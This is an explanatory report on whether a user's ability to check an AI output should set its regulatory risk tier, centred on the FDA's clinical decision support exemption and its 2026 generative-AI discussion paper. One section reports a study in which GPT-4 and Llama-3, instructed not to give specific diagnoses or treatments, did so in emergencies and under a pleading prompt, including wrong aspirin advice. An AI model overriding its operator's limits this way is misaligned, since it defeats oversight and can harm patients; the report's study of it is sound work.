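# Should the user's ability to verify an output set an AI system's risk tier?

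## What does it mean to set a risk tier by whether users can check the output?

Most governments that regulate artificial intelligence sort AI systems into categories by the harm they could do. The category, or risk tier, determines how much scrutiny a system gets before and after release. *Bounding the Black Box* (2026), a proposal for certifying AI systems by statistical tests, treats this as the common model of the European Union, the United States and China. What should decide the tier is less widely agreed. One obvious criterion is the severity of the possible harm. Another is whether the person who receives the output can check it, and several laws already regulate a system less strictly when that person can.

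Suppose two programs help doctors choose treatments and are wrong equally often. One suggests a drug and shows the guideline passage behind the suggestion. The other only gives the drug a suitability score of 82 out of 100. A doctor who has the passage can notice that it excludes people with kidney disease, which the patient has. With only the score, the doctor can accept it, ignore it, or work out the treatment from scratch, in which case the program has saved no work. A regulator might reasonably ask less of the first program's maker, because the doctor has a real chance of stopping a wrong suggestion before it reaches the patient.

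The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) applies a similar test to clinical decision support (CDS), software that gives clinicians information or recommendations about patients' care. Since 2016, US law has exempted some CDS from the rules for medical devices, provided among other things that the clinician can independently review the basis of the recommendations (Criterion 4). *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), the FDA's guidance on the exemption, describes two similar programs. One ranks approved cancer drugs for a patient from a database of clinical studies, identifies the full study reports and picks out the studies that best match the patient. The FDA counts it as exempt. The other ranks depression treatments from a similar database, but the clinician cannot get the full reports or see which studies fit the patient best, and the FDA counts it as a medical device. In giving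 its reasons, the FDA doesn't mention how often either program errs or how serious each disease is.

### What a check does to risk

In many technical fields, risk means the severity of a harm multiplied by its probability. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Risk* (2007), this usage entered risk analysis with a 1975 study of nuclear reactor safety. It has critics, because a 1-in-100,000 chance of killing fifty people counts as a smaller risk than a 1-in-1,000 chance of killing one, and a cautious person may want the opposite order. The EU's AI Act defines risk more vaguely, as the "combination" of probability and severity. Gasiola, Cen and Zufall (2026), in *Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act*, read the Act as putting severity first, so that regulators ask how bad a harm could be before they ask how probable it is.

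A user's check lowers the chance that an error causes harm, but not the severity of that harm. A wrong dose that reaches the patient does the same damage whether or not somebody could have spotted it. How much the check affects the risk tier therefore depends on how the regulator combines probability and severity. If the regulator multiplies them, a good enough check can lower the risk of any system, however dangerous its errors. If the regulator considers severity first, a system whose errors can kill starts in a high tier, and the user's check matters only later, when the regulator considers probability.

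### Four meanings of "can check"

The phrase "the user can check" runs together four separate facts. For the doctor with the guideline passage they are:

1. The doctor could check the suggestion in principle, because the passage is there to read.
2. The doctor has the time and knowledge to check it.
3. The doctor does check it.
4. The doctor catches the error, if there is one.

A law can guarantee access to the passage, but time and knowledge vary with the user. A junior doctor on a night shift may lack the time and knowledge that a cardiologist might have on a quiet afternoon. Verifiability is therefore best defined as how far a particular user can verify a particular output with the time and knowledge they have. It depends on the user and the setting as much as on the software. The FDA partly accounts for this. In its worked examples of Criterion 4, it assumes a clinician with "sufficient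 time and training", and it refuses the exemption to software for urgent decisions because it considers the clinician unlikely to have time to review anything.

No label or interface guarantees that users will check an output or find its errors, because both depend on how users behave. Researchers can measure this behaviour with a seeded-error test, in which they plant known errors in outputs and count how many of them users catch. In one such test, in *EduPanel* (2026), experts reviewing an AI system's ratings of teaching videos caught 44% of the planted errors. They were also nearly as likely to revise their own ratings after a correct AI rating (17%) as after a planted error (21%), so noticing errors seems to have had little influence on their revisions.

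### Verifying an output and reviewing its basis

Verifying an output means finding out whether it is correct without relying on trust in the system. Reviewing its basis means examining the inputs, sources and logic behind it, which is a weaker check. Criterion 4 requires only a review of the basis. The FDA's guidance lists what a clinician needs for that review: the patient information used as input, the general method, the data behind the algorithm, the results of validation studies, and anything missing or unexpected in the patient's record. A doctor could review all of this, find nothing wrong, and still prescribe the wrong drug.

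Fok and Weld (2023), in *In Search of Verifiability*, explain the gap with mazes. Suppose an AI system reports that a maze has a way through. A person given only that answer has to solve the maze to check it, but if the system also draws the path, the person can follow it and confirm the answer in seconds. If the question is instead which of three exits is nearest, a path to the recommended exit shows that the exit is reachable but not whether another is nearer. Fok and Weld expect that people would need to see the shortest path to all three exits before the drawing was much help. A guideline passage is often like the single path, because it shows that the guideline recommends the drug for this condition but not whether another drug would suit this patient better.

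An explanation can also be accurate but incomplete, and so mislead. Fok and Weld describe a program that labels a hostile film review as positive and highlights the text that most influenced the label. The review opens with praise for the special effects and ends by calling the film terrible, so a reader who looks only at the highlighted praise will agree with the wrong label. Other outputs are forecasts, such as whether a defendant will reoffend, and nobody can verify those at the time of use.

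Whether users can check the output seems to matter in practice. Fok and Weld surveyed experiments in which people made decisions with AI advice and an explanation of it. They judged that the explanation allowed verification in five experiments, and in those the person and the AI together did better than either alone. In the others, they found no clear gain of that kind from the explanations. The pattern is only suggestive, because Fok and Weld sorted the studies themselves after the results had been published.

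### How much risk a check removes

How often users check, and how often a check succeeds, are both rates, and they fit into the product account of risk:

residual risk = S × p × (1 − c × d)

Residual risk is the risk that remains after safeguards, including the user's check, are applied. S is the severity of the harm, and p is the chance that an output contains a harmful error. The checking rate, c, is the share of outputs that users check. The detection rate, d, is the share of errors in the checked outputs that users catch. Multiplying c by d gives the share of all errors that users catch, and the rest get through.

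To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose p is 4%, c is 50% and d is 60%. Out of 1,000 outputs, 40 contain a harmful error. Users check half of the outputs, so they see 20 of the errors and catch 12. The other 28 go through, so 2.8% of outputs still carry an uncaught error. A regulator who assumed perfect checking would set c and d at 100% and count no uncaught errors. A regulator who ignored checking would count 40, which is too high but closer to the correct figure of 28.

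Because the two rates multiply, a high rate of one can't make up for a low rate of the other. If users checked every output but still caught only 60% of the errors, 16 errors would remain, and if they caught every error in the outputs they checked but checked only half, 20 would remain. Gasiola and colleagues point out that a harm can be improbable in any single interaction and likely over a year of them. If each output has a 2.8% chance of containing an uncaught error, and errors occur independently, a clinic that uses 100 outputs has about a 94% chance of letting at least one error through. Severity can also affect risk far more than checking does. The check in this example removes 30% of the risk, whereas severity (S) could easily differ a hundredfold between a program that suggests vitamins and one that doses chemotherapy.

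The formula makes two simplifications that matter for regulation. The first is that it spreads errors evenly over checked and unchecked outputs, although a user who knows where errors are likely can catch more of them by checking there. In *The Checking Problem*, Ahuja (2026) ran six document tasks from financial services through several AI tools and calculated how much of the output a person would have to review to keep the remaining errors within 1% of items. When a tool gave no indication of its confidence, the reviewer had no basis for skipping any answer and had to check 100% of them. When the tool cited its sources and gave a confidence level for each answer, the figure fell to 49%, and the 1% limit held in 17 of 20 configurations. About 5% of the items were wrong in this second case, so reviewing a random half would have left errors in more than 2.5% of items. The reduction comes from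 the confidence levels, which let the reviewer prioritize which answers to check. Ahuja did not test citations without confidence levels.

The formula also treats c and d as fixed, and they are not. Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, also multiplies the error rate by the chance that a check misses the error, but lets the worker decide how many minutes to spend checking. Suppose that a flaw takes five minutes on average to find, ten to repair, and 600 to clean up after if the worker misses it. In Lijo's model, checking is then no longer worth the time once fewer than about 0.85% of drafts are faulty. Above that level, a worker who judges the AI's error rate correctly lets through about 0.85%, however good the AI is. As the AI improves, this worker checks less, so the work gets faster without becoming more accurate. A worker who overrates the AI checks even less and lets more errors through.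 Lijo describes an ideal worker, not real ones, and under other assumptions the rate of missed errors does not stay constant. Even so, a regulator would be rash to measure checking once and assume that the figure still holds after the software has improved.

### The appeal of the idea and the doubts about it

Regulators have few expert reviewers, and new AI products arrive quickly. Grieman and Early (2023), in *A Risk-based Approach to AI Regulation*, thought it unrealistic for a regulator to investigate every application in any depth. They proposed setting the regulatory burden by how well people understand a system's inputs and can foresee its effects. The inputs to a program that reads X-rays would count as well understood, since radiologists already read the same images. Setting tiers by verifiability follows similar reasoning, since it reserves the few expert reviewers for products whose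 errors nobody else can catch.

Such tiers also give developers a reason to show their sources. The law firm Katten advises developers who want to stay outside US device regulation to invest in labelling and interfaces that support a clinician's independent judgement. They also suit governments that want lighter rules. Gonzalez and Newberger (2026) report in *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood* that the FDA commissioner presented the agency's January 2026 revisions as a way to "cut unnecessary regulation and promote innovation".

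The same incentive also gives reason for doubt, because a maker who can earn a lighter tier by displaying sources will display them whether or not they help anyone find a mistake. Gasiola and colleagues use the term "risk hacking" for the ways companies could pick whichever measure of risk puts their systems in a lower tier. Users are also prone to automation bias, the tendency to follow an automated suggestion too readily or to miss what it fails to mention.

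Safety engineers guard against accidents with several barriers in a row. The main difficulty, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, is keeping the barriers independent, so that no single cause can defeat them all. A user's check is hardly independent of the AI system when the same output contains both the error and the evidence used to check it. A fluent summary that misreports a study can mislead the doctor about both the study and the drug. If the regulator has dropped its own review because the doctor can check the summary, there is one fewer barrier to catch the error.

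Checking is also easiest when an output rests on one source. A synthesised output combines many sources or steps, so no single source can confirm its conclusions. A doctor who opens one of forty cited studies learns little about whether the overall conclusion is right. Researchers in scalable oversight are looking for ways to supervise AI on work that people cannot reliably judge unaided, in some cases by giving the person a second AI system as an assistant.

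## When does a clinician's ability to review advice exempt software from US device rules?

The US exemption for clinical decision support (CDS) comes from the 21st Century Cures Act, which became law in December 2016. The Act added section 520(o) to the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, which gives the FDA its authority over medical devices. Section 520(o) excludes five kinds of software from the legal definition of a device. Four do fairly routine work, such as running a hospital's administration, keeping patient records, transferring test data and encouraging healthy habits. The fifth, in section 520(o)(1)(E), is CDS. In a 2022 webinar, FDA staff described the exempted software as low risk and said the agency had already been declining to regulate much of it.

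The FDA sorts devices into three classes by risk, and exempt software is in none of them. It avoids the agency's device requirements before and after sale, according to *A New Era for Clinical Decision Support Software*, a summary by the law firm Haynes Boone. The maker of a device may need clearance or approval before selling it, and must later report deaths and serious injuries that the device may have caused. The maker of exempt software has neither duty and doesn't have to apply for the exemption. Companies can judge for themselves whether their software is exempt, but officials at an FDA town hall for industry, *Clinical Decision Support Software, Final Guidance* (2026), invited those that are unsure to ask the agency.

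### The four criteria

CDS software is exempt only if it meets all four of these criteria:

1. It does not acquire, process or analyse a medical image, a signal from a laboratory test instrument, or a signal or pattern from equipment such as a heart monitor.
2. It displays, analyses or prints medical information, either about a patient or of a general kind, such as clinical studies and guidelines.
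3. It supports health care professionals, or gives them recommendations, in preventing, diagnosing or treating a disease.
4. It enables those professionals to review the basis of its recommendations independently, so that they do not rely primarily on the recommendations.

Only Criterion 4 concerns the user's ability to check the output, so a product that is easy to check can still fail Criterion 1. The FDA counts software that measures a nodule on an X-ray as a device, even though the radiologist can see the same X-ray. A radiologist's written report of the nodule is medical information, so software that works from the report can still be exempt. Similarly, a single blood glucose result is medical information, but the stream of readings from a continuous glucose monitor is a pattern.

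Criterion 3 limits the exemption to advice for professionals, so software that advises patients remains a device. The FDA's definition of professionals includes nurses, pharmacists, dentists, clinical social workers and technologists as well as doctors, and these groups would differ a good deal in how well they could check the same recommendation.

None of the four criteria mentions how much harm a wrong recommendation could do. Two exceptions, which the FDA puts in a footnote, do take severity into account. The exemption does not cover software that meets the criteria for Class III, the highest-risk class of device. The Secretary of Health and Human Services can also end the exemption for a particular software function by finding that it is reasonably likely to have serious adverse health consequences. That finding requires public notice and a comment period, and the software stays exempt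 until the Secretary makes it.

All four criteria depend on what the software is "intended" to do. For Criterion 4, the maker must intend both that clinicians can review the advice and that they don't rely primarily on it. The statute sets no minimum for the checking rate or the detection rate (c and d in the formula for residual risk), so a program that displays every source could qualify even if no clinician ever opened one. Concealing the inputs would disqualify a program even if every clinician who used it looked up the answer elsewhere first. A test of intent is practical because a company has to know a product's status before it has users whose behaviour anyone could measure. But the criteria don't require measurement later either, and since makers of exempt software don't have to report to the FDA, the agency may never learn how many errors clinicians missed.

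### What the FDA expects under Criterion 4

The FDA's guidance is not binding, and a company may take another approach that enables independent review. The FDA recommends that the software or its labelling state the product's purpose, intended users and intended patients, as well as the inputs, method, data and validation results that a clinician needs for a review. The labelling should use plain language and explain how to obtain the inputs, why they matter and what quality of data the software needs. It should also let clinicians tell whether the data behind the algorithm come from patients like their own, whether the developers tested the algorithm on separate data, and for which groups its performance is poor or unknown. These recommendations apply even if the algorithm is proprietary.

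Most of the FDA's list describes the product in general. A clinician who reads that the software did well in a trial has a reason to trust it, but still hasn't checked its recommendation for a given patient. The patient-specific part of the list, such as a warning about missing data, comes closer to verification. The FDA adds that clinicians benefit from seeing how the software applied its logic to the patient, for example by matching the patient's details to a guideline's criteria.

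*2026 FDA Guidance* (2026), a transcript by the consultancy Innolitics, includes an example of software that fails only Criterion 4. The program uses a woman's medical record and the radiologist's findings to suggest follow-up options after her annual mammogram. Its developers trained it on 100,000 cases from 10 clinical sites, its labelling describes its purpose, users and outputs, and the FDA doesn't criticise its accuracy. The FDA still counts it as a device because clinicians can't tell which information it takes from the record, whether the training and validation data were independent, how the cases were distributed by breast density and ethnicity, or which variables most influenced the recommendation.

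A developer could respond to such an example by disclosing everything, but in 2026 the FDA added a warning against "information overload." It asks developers to put the information most relevant to the decision first and make further detail available to those who want it. This is sensible, but it leaves the developer to decide what a busy clinician sees first. An error is harder to find if the evidence of it is three clicks away, and the FDA doesn't say how a developer should test the arrangement.

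The guidance comes closest to such a test in one sentence, which says that "in some cases" developers may need usability testing to find out whether their software meets Criterion 4. When asked at the town hall what evidence would be suitable, the FDA's representative said the agency had no specific recommendations but might request information on usability testing if it doubted that a product met the criterion. Even a good usability result might only show that clinicians can find and understand the sources. To learn whether they notice mistakes, the developer would need a seeded-error test.

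### Decisions that leave no time for review

Software for urgent decisions fails Criterion 4 because the clinician is unlikely to have time to review its advice. The FDA adds that urgency makes automation bias worse, since the clinician has too little time to consider other information. The only research it cites for this claim is a 2004 paper from an aeronautics conference.

Several of the FDA's examples come in pairs that differ mainly in urgency. The FDA does not intend to regulate a program that estimates a patient's risk of future heart attacks and similar events from weight, smoking, blood pressure and a blood test, but it still oversees a version that predicts such an event within the next 24 hours. It also does not intend to regulate a program that recommends a course of care for chronic low back pain, but this leniency does not extend to one for acute back pain after an injury. The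 FDA takes the same lenient approach to software that estimates a patient's chance of dying within 90 days or a year of a lung transplant, provided the software uses clinical characteristics and published evidence to help plan the operation. Software that predicts death during the operation from near real-time measurements is a device.

The transplant example shows how much the test differs from one based on severity. The patient may die in either case, but a doctor planning a transplant has time to question the estimate. When the doctor has no time, the FDA's review before sale replaces the check that the doctor can't make. This division is coherent as long as doctors who have time to check the estimate do so.

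The dividing line is vague. FDA officials said at the town hall that a prediction of harm within 24 hours does not always fail Criterion 4, and that use in acute or intensive care does not by itself determine whether software meets the criterion. An alert can qualify if it leaves the clinician enough time to consider its basis. The agency has not said how much time is enough, or how a developer should allow for the other patients the clinician is treating at the same time.

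### What changed between 2022 and 2026

The FDA published draft guidance in 2017 and 2019, and the first final version in September 2022. In the 2019 draft, the FDA relied on an international regulators' framework that sorts medical software partly by the seriousness of the patient's condition. It also proposed not to enforce the device rules for some CDS that still counted as a device. The FDA received 67 sets of comments on this draft and dropped both the framework and the proposal from the final version.

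Under the 2022 guidance's strict reading of Criterion 3, software failed if it gave one specific diagnosis or treatment instead of a list of options, produced a treatment plan for a specific patient, or supported time-critical decisions. FDA staff justified the preference for lists by citing automation bias, in which a user who sees a single answer is more likely to accept it without considering other information.

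In January 2026 the FDA softened this position but kept its reading of the statute, under which software that gives one specific recommendation fails Criterion 3 and is legally a device. If only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets every other criterion, the FDA now intends to exercise enforcement discretion, meaning it will not enforce the device requirements. Its examples include software that recommends a particular antibiotic and software that drafts a treatment plan for a patient with cognitive impairment. This policy gives developers much the same freedom as the exemption would, but less security, because the FDA can withdraw the policy without a change in the law.

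The law firm Covington points out that the FDA does not define "clinically appropriate" or explain how a developer should establish that only one option is clinically appropriate. Whether the software shows one option or a list also matters for checking, because a doctor shown a single antibiotic has no alternatives to compare it with.

In 2022 the FDA excluded time-critical software from the exemption under both Criterion 3 and Criterion 4, but since 2026 it has done so only under Criterion 4. The January 6 version of the guidance still contained a stray reference to time-critical decisions under Criterion 3, which National Law Review suggested might be an oversight. The FDA deleted it when it reissued the guidance on January 29. Covington judges that the agency's overall approach to urgent software is unchanged. But the reason for the exclusion is now clearer, because it rests entirely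 on the clinician's inability to review the advice.

Both changes make Criterion 4 more important. In 2022, the list of options was a second safeguard against automation bias. For many products, the main safeguard left is now the clinician's review of the basis for the advice.

### A kidney-disease list and a chatbot

The FDA's guidance includes an example program that lists treatment options for end-stage kidney disease and meets the four criteria for exemption fairly easily. It takes the diagnosis, laboratory results and demographic details from the patient's record, so it analyses no image or signal (Criterion 1) and uses only medical information (Criterion 2). It gives a clinician a list of options, not an instruction (Criterion 3). For Criterion 4, it identifies the practice guidelines it applies, shows how the patient's details match the guidelines' conditions for each treatment, and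 reports any expected information missing from the record. The decision is not urgent, and the FDA assumes that the clinician has the time and training to understand the guidelines.

A clinician could check this program by hand. If it listed a treatment for a patient with heart failure that the guideline reserves for patients without it, the clinician could find the mistake. The same check would not reveal that the guideline is out of date or that the record contains another patient's laboratory result.

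A large language model is much harder to classify. A doctor might type in a 58-year-old patient's symptoms, medicines and recent blood results, and ask what is causing the patient's fatigue and what to do next.

Typed blood results are medical information, so this question raises no problem under Criterion 1. The next question might raise one if the doctor uploads a photograph of a rash or pastes in hourly oxygen readings, because the model would then have to analyse a medical image or what the FDA regards as a pattern. A developer can block photographs fairly easily, but a column of numbers in a text box is harder to exclude.

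For Criterion 2, the FDA expects information from "well-understood and accepted sources", such as guidelines, textbooks and peer-reviewed studies. A model that retrieves and cites such documents comes closer to meeting this expectation than one that answers only from its training data. But the retrieving model also uses what it learned in training to select and interpret the documents, and its citations don't cover that.

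The answer's form determines whether it meets Criterion 3. A list of five possible causes of fatigue, ranked by likelihood, would count as recommendations. A single diagnosis with a drug and a dose would look more like a directive, and would need the FDA to exercise enforcement discretion. The same model can produce either form, sometimes in response to the same question.

Criterion 4 is the most difficult. The chatbot does well on inputs, because the doctor typed them and so knows what they were. Validation is harder. The kidney program's maker can report how the program performed for patients with kidney disease, but the maker of a model that answers any question has no single group of patients to report on.

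The harder question is whether "the basis" of a recommendation means the evidence that supports it or the process that produced it. In the kidney program the two are nearly the same, because the program produces its list by applying the guideline it displays. A language model can write a persuasive rationale and cite real studies, but the rationale is also generated text and may not describe how the model arrived at its answer. If the basis is the supporting evidence, a chatbot with accurate citations could meet the requirement, because the doctor can judge the evidence without knowing how the model found it. If the basis is the process, it is hard to see how any current language model could meet it. The FDA recommends providing both kinds of information and has not said which one a language model could omit.

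When asked about language models at the town hall, the FDA restated Criterion 4, saying that such software "may meet" it if the software sufficiently enables a clinician to review the basis of its recommendations. The FDA lists AI among the methods that a developer might summarise on a label, so Covington slightly overstates when it describes the 2026 guidance as silent on AI. But Covington is right that the agency has not explained how it will regulate chatbots for clinicians.

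The uncertainty affects products already in wide use. One is OpenEvidence, a chatbot that answers clinicians' questions from the medical literature. The consultancy Hardian Health, in *The FDA's 2026 Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Guidance Update*, finds it unclear whether OpenEvidence is a device, exempt CDS or neither, since users can ask it almost anything and it can give almost any answer. There is no official list of exempt chatbots, because a company that considers its chatbot exempt files nothing with the FDA. Makers of general-purpose chatbots usually rely instead on stating that their products are not for medical advice, since software without a medical purpose is not a device, whatever doctors use it for. The same question of purpose arises with chatbots for patients. Martin and Peile (2026), in *AI in Medicine*, call ChatGPT Health an unregulated medical device.

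### Industry's objection: the FDA reads the exemption too narrowly

Developers and some members of Congress objected to the 2022 guidance because they thought the FDA had added conditions that were not in the statute. Senator Bill Cassidy made this complaint in April 2024, according to Medmarc's *FDA Overhauls Guidance for Clinical Decision Support*. Part of the dispute was over the plural "recommendations" in Criterion 3, which the FDA appeared to give weight to when it required a list of options. According to Covington, if only one treatment was appropriate, a developer seemed to have to add others that no good doctor would choose. Adding bad options to a list is hardly a safeguard and could cause errors.

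In practice, the FDA now largely tolerates software that gives a single recommendation, though it has not conceded that the law exempts it. Medmarc reports no comparable backlash against the 2026 version of the guidance. A strict critic could still object that Congress had already exempted this software, so its exemption should not depend on the agency's discretion.

Critics also argued that Congress said nothing about urgency. The statute doesn't mention it, but the FDA has a good reply under Criterion 4, which requires that the software be intended to enable independent review. A maker can hardly intend that if it designs the software for moments when nobody has time to review its advice. The reply is less convincing for intermediate cases. National Law Review notes that "time-critical" could describe many health care settings, and a developer of hospital software has little guidance on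 whether its own product counts. A broad reading could also discourage useful tools. If a company drops a warning system for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, because it can't afford the FDA's review, some patients lose a warning that might have saved them. Even without the exemption, a company can lawfully sell such a system if it shows the FDA that the system works.

### Researchers' objection: language models give device-like advice without review

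Other critics worry that too much escapes review. Weissman, Mankowitz and Kanter (2025), in *Unregulated large language models produce medical device-like output*, tested whether language models would stay within the limits of exempt software when told to. They used 2024 versions of GPT-4 and Llama-3. At the time, the FDA had authorised no language model as a CDS device. They told each model that it was a decision-support tool in a doctor's office, that the FDA had not authorised it, and that it must therefore support the clinician's judgement without replacing or directing it. They specifically warned it against giving a particular diagnosis or treatment, especially in an emergency.

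The researchers then asked each model about preventive care for a patient and about an emergency, and finally repeated the request for help as a "desperate intern" who didn't know what to do. The scenarios covered five clinical settings, and the emergencies included cardiac arrest, sepsis and opioid overdose. Because a model's answers vary, they ran each scenario five times, which gave 25 responses per model for each type of request.

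Both models' final answers on preventive care stayed within the limits, although Llama-3 sometimes began a device-like answer and then replaced it with a refusal. In emergencies, all of GPT-4's responses and 52% of Llama-3's gave a specific diagnosis or treatment that would make the software a device. Weissman and colleagues also tried a longer instruction with 48 examples of device and non-device software quoted from the FDA's guidance, but the overall rates in emergencies did not change. With the intern's plea, GPT-4's rate of device-like answers fell from 80% under the short instruction to 68% under the long one, while Llama-3's rose from 36% to 76%.

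Weissman and colleagues judged all the suggestions clinically appropriate. That is surprising, because their own summary of the responses shows Llama-3 recommending aspirin for anaphylaxis and opioid overdose, and aspirin treats neither. A trained clinician would probably notice the error, but a bystander might not. A bystander could also follow several of the other suggestions, such as calling an ambulance or giving naloxone for an overdose.

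The study is limited evidence about the exemption. It tested two models that are well out of date, with only two kinds of instruction, outside a real clinic. It compared their answers with non-binding guidance that the FDA has since revised, and some specific recommendations that counted as device-like then might now qualify for enforcement discretion. The revision matters less for the emergency results, because the FDA still excludes time-critical advice. The study also did not examine whether a clinician could review the basis of any answer. The instruction covered directing the clinician's judgement but did not require the models to show their sources, so the results bear on Criterion 3 and on urgency much more than on the rest of Criterion 4.

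A developer could also reply that legal status depends on intended use. If a company sells a chatbot for routine office questions and a doctor asks it about a cardiac arrest, the doctor has gone beyond the intended use. That is a fair point about legal responsibility, but it doesn't make the advice easier to check. An exemption based on intended use protects patients only if actual use stays close to it, and in this experiment a written instruction was not enough to ensure that. Weissman and colleagues did not test the stronger methods available to developers, such as separate filters that block emergency questions.

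In an interview with Penn LDI, a health-policy institute at the University of Pennsylvania, Weissman also criticized the guidance itself. He said that many of its assumptions are not necessarily based on evidence, such as the assumption that clinicians cannot adequately review advice in a time-critical emergency. He added that neither "time-critical emergency" nor understanding the basis of a recommendation has a clear definition, and that both need more empirical work. The industry's lawyers agree with him that "time-critical" is vague.

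Weissman and colleagues suggest that developers could find better ways to keep a model to an approved use. They suggest that the FDA could instead authorise "generalised" decision support that is not tied to one disease or purpose, or assess the company rather than each product. Either of these FDA changes would suit a language model better than the current system, in which the FDA authorises a device for a specific use. But Weissman told Penn LDI that he didn't think anyone yet knew how to ensure safety and effectiveness across such a broad range of uses.

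## Should AI for patients count as riskier because patients cannot check it?

Software that advises patients falls outside the exemption for clinical decision support, so the FDA oversees it as a medical device. *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, an FDA discussion paper dated August 18, 2026, discusses how strict that oversight should be for devices that use generative AI, meaning AI that composes text or images in response to open-ended requests.

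The paper is a discussion paper, not draft or final guidance, and it changes no policy. The FDA leaves open whether it has the legal authority for the ideas in it. The agency asked the public 26 questions and took comments until October 19. The paper covers only functions that are already medical devices, so a developer cannot use it to determine whether a chatbot is a device, as Covington points out in *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026).

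### A grid with two axes

The FDA sketches a grid for comparing the risks of different functions. One axis is how independently the function acts. The law firm Crowell & Moring, in *FDA Seeks Input for Regulating GenAI-Powered Medical Devices* (2026), lists the four steps along it:

1. Non-directive information, such as a score for the risk of a future heart attack or similar event.
2. Information that directs an action, such as a strongly worded recommendation to seek emergency care.
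3. Action under the supervision of a health care professional.
4. Fully autonomous action.

"Action" here includes assigning a diagnosis, prescribing a drug or starting a set of clinical orders. The other axis is the severity of the harm that could follow if somebody relied on an incorrect output, from limited to severe. Risk increases along both axes. The consultancy Innolitics, in *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026), places several of the FDA's own examples on the grid:

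| Function | Type | Harm from relying on a wrong output |
|---|---|---|
| Suggests hydrocortisone cream for poison ivy | Information | Lower |
| Advises whether to go to hospital with chest pain | Information | Higher |
| Advises how to adjust long-acting insulin | Information | Higher |
| Prescribes antibiotics for confirmed strep throat | Autonomous action | Lower |
| Starts orders for a clot-dissolving drug after a stroke | Autonomous action | Higher |

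Advice about insulin ranks high for severity even though the software only informs. Similarly, the two autonomous functions are equally independent, but a needless course of antibiotics usually does much less harm than a clot-dissolving drug given to the wrong patient.

*Regulating a Moving Target* (Lenz, 2026) compares the axes to the probability and severity of harm in ISO 14971, the international standard for managing the risks of medical devices. As a function becomes more autonomous, people oversee it less, so a wrong output is more likely to cause harm. In the formula for residual risk, full autonomy sets the checking rate (c) to zero, because nobody sees the output before it takes effect. The activity axis therefore already shows whether somebody has an opportunity to check the output, but not whether that person knows enough to check it.

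### Where the user's knowledge enters

The FDA raises verifiability separately from the two axes, as a possible reason to rank a function as riskier. Patients may lack the knowledge to evaluate an output or recognise a wrong one, so a function for patients may carry more risk than one for professionals, as Applied Clinical Trials reports in *FDA Seeks Public Input on Regulatory Framework for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026). The FDA also asks how to treat tools that generalists use in place of specialists.

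The agency is also concerned about some outputs that nobody can easily check. Crowell & Moring report that it may rank measurement, signal-processing and laboratory-test functions higher for consequences, even when they don't direct any action, because users often can't verify the basis of the result. A specialist who reads a potassium level can ask whether it fits the patient's condition, but can't work out the level by looking at the patient. This may also explain Criterion 1, which excludes software that analyses images and signals from the CDS exemption but doesn't mention whether users can check the output.

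According to the law firm Arnold & Porter, in *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026), the FDA writes that considering whether a user has enough clinical knowledge to evaluate an output appears consistent with Criterion 4, the exemption's condition on independent review. The two approaches still differ a good deal, because software either meets Criterion 4 or fails it, whereas the user's knowledge could move a function on the grid by degrees. By asking about generalists and specialists, the FDA also acknowledges differences among professionals that the exemption ignores.

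Innolitics reports that the FDA may place functions for patients higher on the consequences axis. This seems to be the wrong axis, because a user's check changes the probability of harm, not its severity. The FDA's choice is partly defensible because a patient at home may also be slower to notice that something is going wrong, so the harm could progress further before anyone treats it. But if regulators treat consequences as a fixed property of the product, a maker who gives patients a good way to check the output may not get a lower risk rating for it.

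### Conversations that turn into instructions

The grid suits a single output, such as a risk score, better than a conversation. A patient might ask a chatbot what long-acting insulin does, mention that her blood sugar has been high every morning, and then ask what to do about it tonight. By then, the chatbot may be telling her what dose to take. The FDA is considering how to assess such systems over realistic conversations, because their answers can start out harmless and become directive later.

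The patient will probably find the answers harder to check as the same conversation goes on. She can look up what long-acting insulin does in a reference work, but not the right dose for her own readings. According to Hall Render's *FDA Seeks Input on the Future of GenAI-Enabled Medical Device Oversight* (2026), the FDA regards directiveness as a continuum, and an output may become more directive as it becomes more specific, personal or oriented to action. Those changes often also make an output harder to check against a general source.

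Hall Render adds that careful wording may not lower the rank. An output can direct an action without words such as "recommend" or "should", and adding "talk to your doctor" may not make it less directive. The patient with high blood sugar already has a dose on her screen and can inject it before she speaks to a doctor. The disclaimer doesn't ensure that a qualified person checks the dose first. If the software sent the dose to a clinician, who had to approve it before the patient saw it, the check would be part of the product.

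The FDA raises a related concern about tools that tell people whether to seek care. They can delay care that a patient needs, or send people to hospital unnecessarily, which costs money, causes anxiety and eventually weakens trust. A doctor can find the mistake when a patient goes to hospital unnecessarily, but a patient whom the tool wrongly reassures may see no one who could correct it. Both errors matter, but a regulator who cares about verification has a reason to worry more about false reassurance.

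### One system, several risk tiers

If the risk tier depends on what the user knows, it applies to an output and its user together, and the same software could fall into several tiers. As an example with invented figures, suppose a program suggests changes to insulin doses, and 40 of every 1,000 suggestions contain a harmful error. If diabetes specialists catch 60% of the errors, 16 remain. If general practitioners catch 30%, 28 remain, and if patients catch 5%, 38 remain. The program and the severity of its errors are the same in all three cases.

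In this example, patients miss about 2.4 times as many errors as specialists do. This difference is large, but products can differ far more in how severe their errors are, so the user's knowledge looks like a good reason to adjust a product's risk rank but a weaker reason to set it.

The label "patient" is also only a rough guide to what a user can check. Patients often know better than their doctors which tablets they took this morning and how they reacted to a drug last year, so they may catch errors in the software's input. A person who has managed diabetes for twenty years may recognise an implausible insulin dose sooner than a doctor who rarely prescribes insulin. But most patients would struggle to judge which diagnosis better fits a set of symptoms. A regulator who wanted to be exact would ask which errors matter most in a given product and whether its users could recognise them.

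The FDA's ideas about testing could accommodate separate tiers. The agency would evaluate the finished product as the maker intends to deploy it, not the foundation model (the general-purpose AI model) it runs on. A company could therefore sell one version to specialists and another to patients, and submit different evidence for each. The evidence could range from tests on past patients' data, to "shadow deployment", in which the device runs during real care but clinicians don't see its outputs, to a prospective clinical study. According to Innolitics, one proposed group of tests would examine how well a device communicates, including whether it allows for users' health literacy and how it affects automation bias. For a patient version, those results could matter as much as the results of tests of its medical knowledge.

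Covington notes that the FDA has not said how much scrutiny products in each region of the grid would face, or how the grid relates to the three existing device classes, so the burden a higher rank would place on makers is still unknown.

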